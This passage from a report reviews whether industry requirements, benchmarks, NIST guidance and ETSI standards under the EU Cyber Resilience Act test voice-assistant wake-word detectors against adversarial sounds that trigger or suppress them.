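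Amazon's security requirements cover signed software updates, encrypted connections and a hardware switch for the microphones, but not sounds that fool the detector. They do require each company to explain publicly how researchers can report vulnerabilities, so an outsider who finds a successful attack can report it. It is unclear how many new devices will go through this process, because the developer tools for building Alexa into other companies' devices are no longer generally available, according to Amazon's *AVS Testing Tools and Resources*.

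Open benchmarks also focus on ordinary errors. Picovoice, which sells a wake-word engine, publishes the data and programs it uses to compare its engine with others. It advises buyers to ask for false alarms per hour and to find out which accents, noise and echo a vendor tested with, but its advice does not cover attacks. A benchmark could add a set of adversarial sounds, but developers would soon train their detectors on them, and the score would then measure resistance only to attacks the detectors had been trained on.

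### Standards and European law

Testers can use NIST's taxonomy as a shared vocabulary. Its definition of white-box attacks covers attackers who know about the defence. The taxonomy classifies attacks and discusses ways to mitigate them, but it doesn't provide a test procedure. Its overview of data types has only one sentence on audio, which says that researchers have attacked audio systems.

The European standards organisation ETSI has a specification for voice-controlled home devices, *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things; Requirements for Smart Voice-Controlled Devices* (2024). It recognises that voice control gives attackers more ways in. Its headings cover topics such as passwords, updates, personal data and input validation, but none refers to adversarial sound. The specification also excludes assistants built into cars, where Li and colleagues thought a suppression attack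 would be most dangerous.

ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026) is newer and may carry more legal weight, because it is a draft standard supporting the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. The draft has requirements for showing users when a device is capturing audio, which could help them notice an activation attack. Its availability requirements include recovery after a loss of power or network connection, limits on incoming traffic and notices when a function is unavailable. A device under a suppression attack would probably give no such notice, because its software would not detect that anyone had said the wake word.

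No requirement title in the draft refers to adversarial sound. The requirement to validate external input might cover it, but the draft's examples of input checks are for a year of birth and for database commands hidden in text. A filter for malformed text would not recognise music that lowers a detector's score.

The draft sets limits on false acceptance and false rejection, but only for confirming a user's identity. At the lowest level, a system that relies on a physical trait such as a voice may accept the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts and reject the right one at most once in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the first limit would take about 30,000 attempts without an error, but the assessment requires testers to determine the rate without specifying how many attempts to make. For a wake-word detector that makes 100 decisions a second, the same limit would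 allow 36 false acceptances an hour.

The Cyber Resilience Act takes full effect in December 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act*. CADE's *ETSI opens approval process for 17 standards supporting the EU Cyber* gives September to November 2026 as the expected approval period for the drafts, and the EU would still have to recognise them as harmonised standards. A test with adversarial sound would fit the draft's format, in which each assessment lists the preparation, the activities and the conditions for a pass. ETSI would have to set a maximum loudness, a minimum number of speakers and an acceptable rise in misses compared with ordinary music. It would also have to give the laboratory time to search for new sounds, because manufacturers could prepare for any fixed recording.
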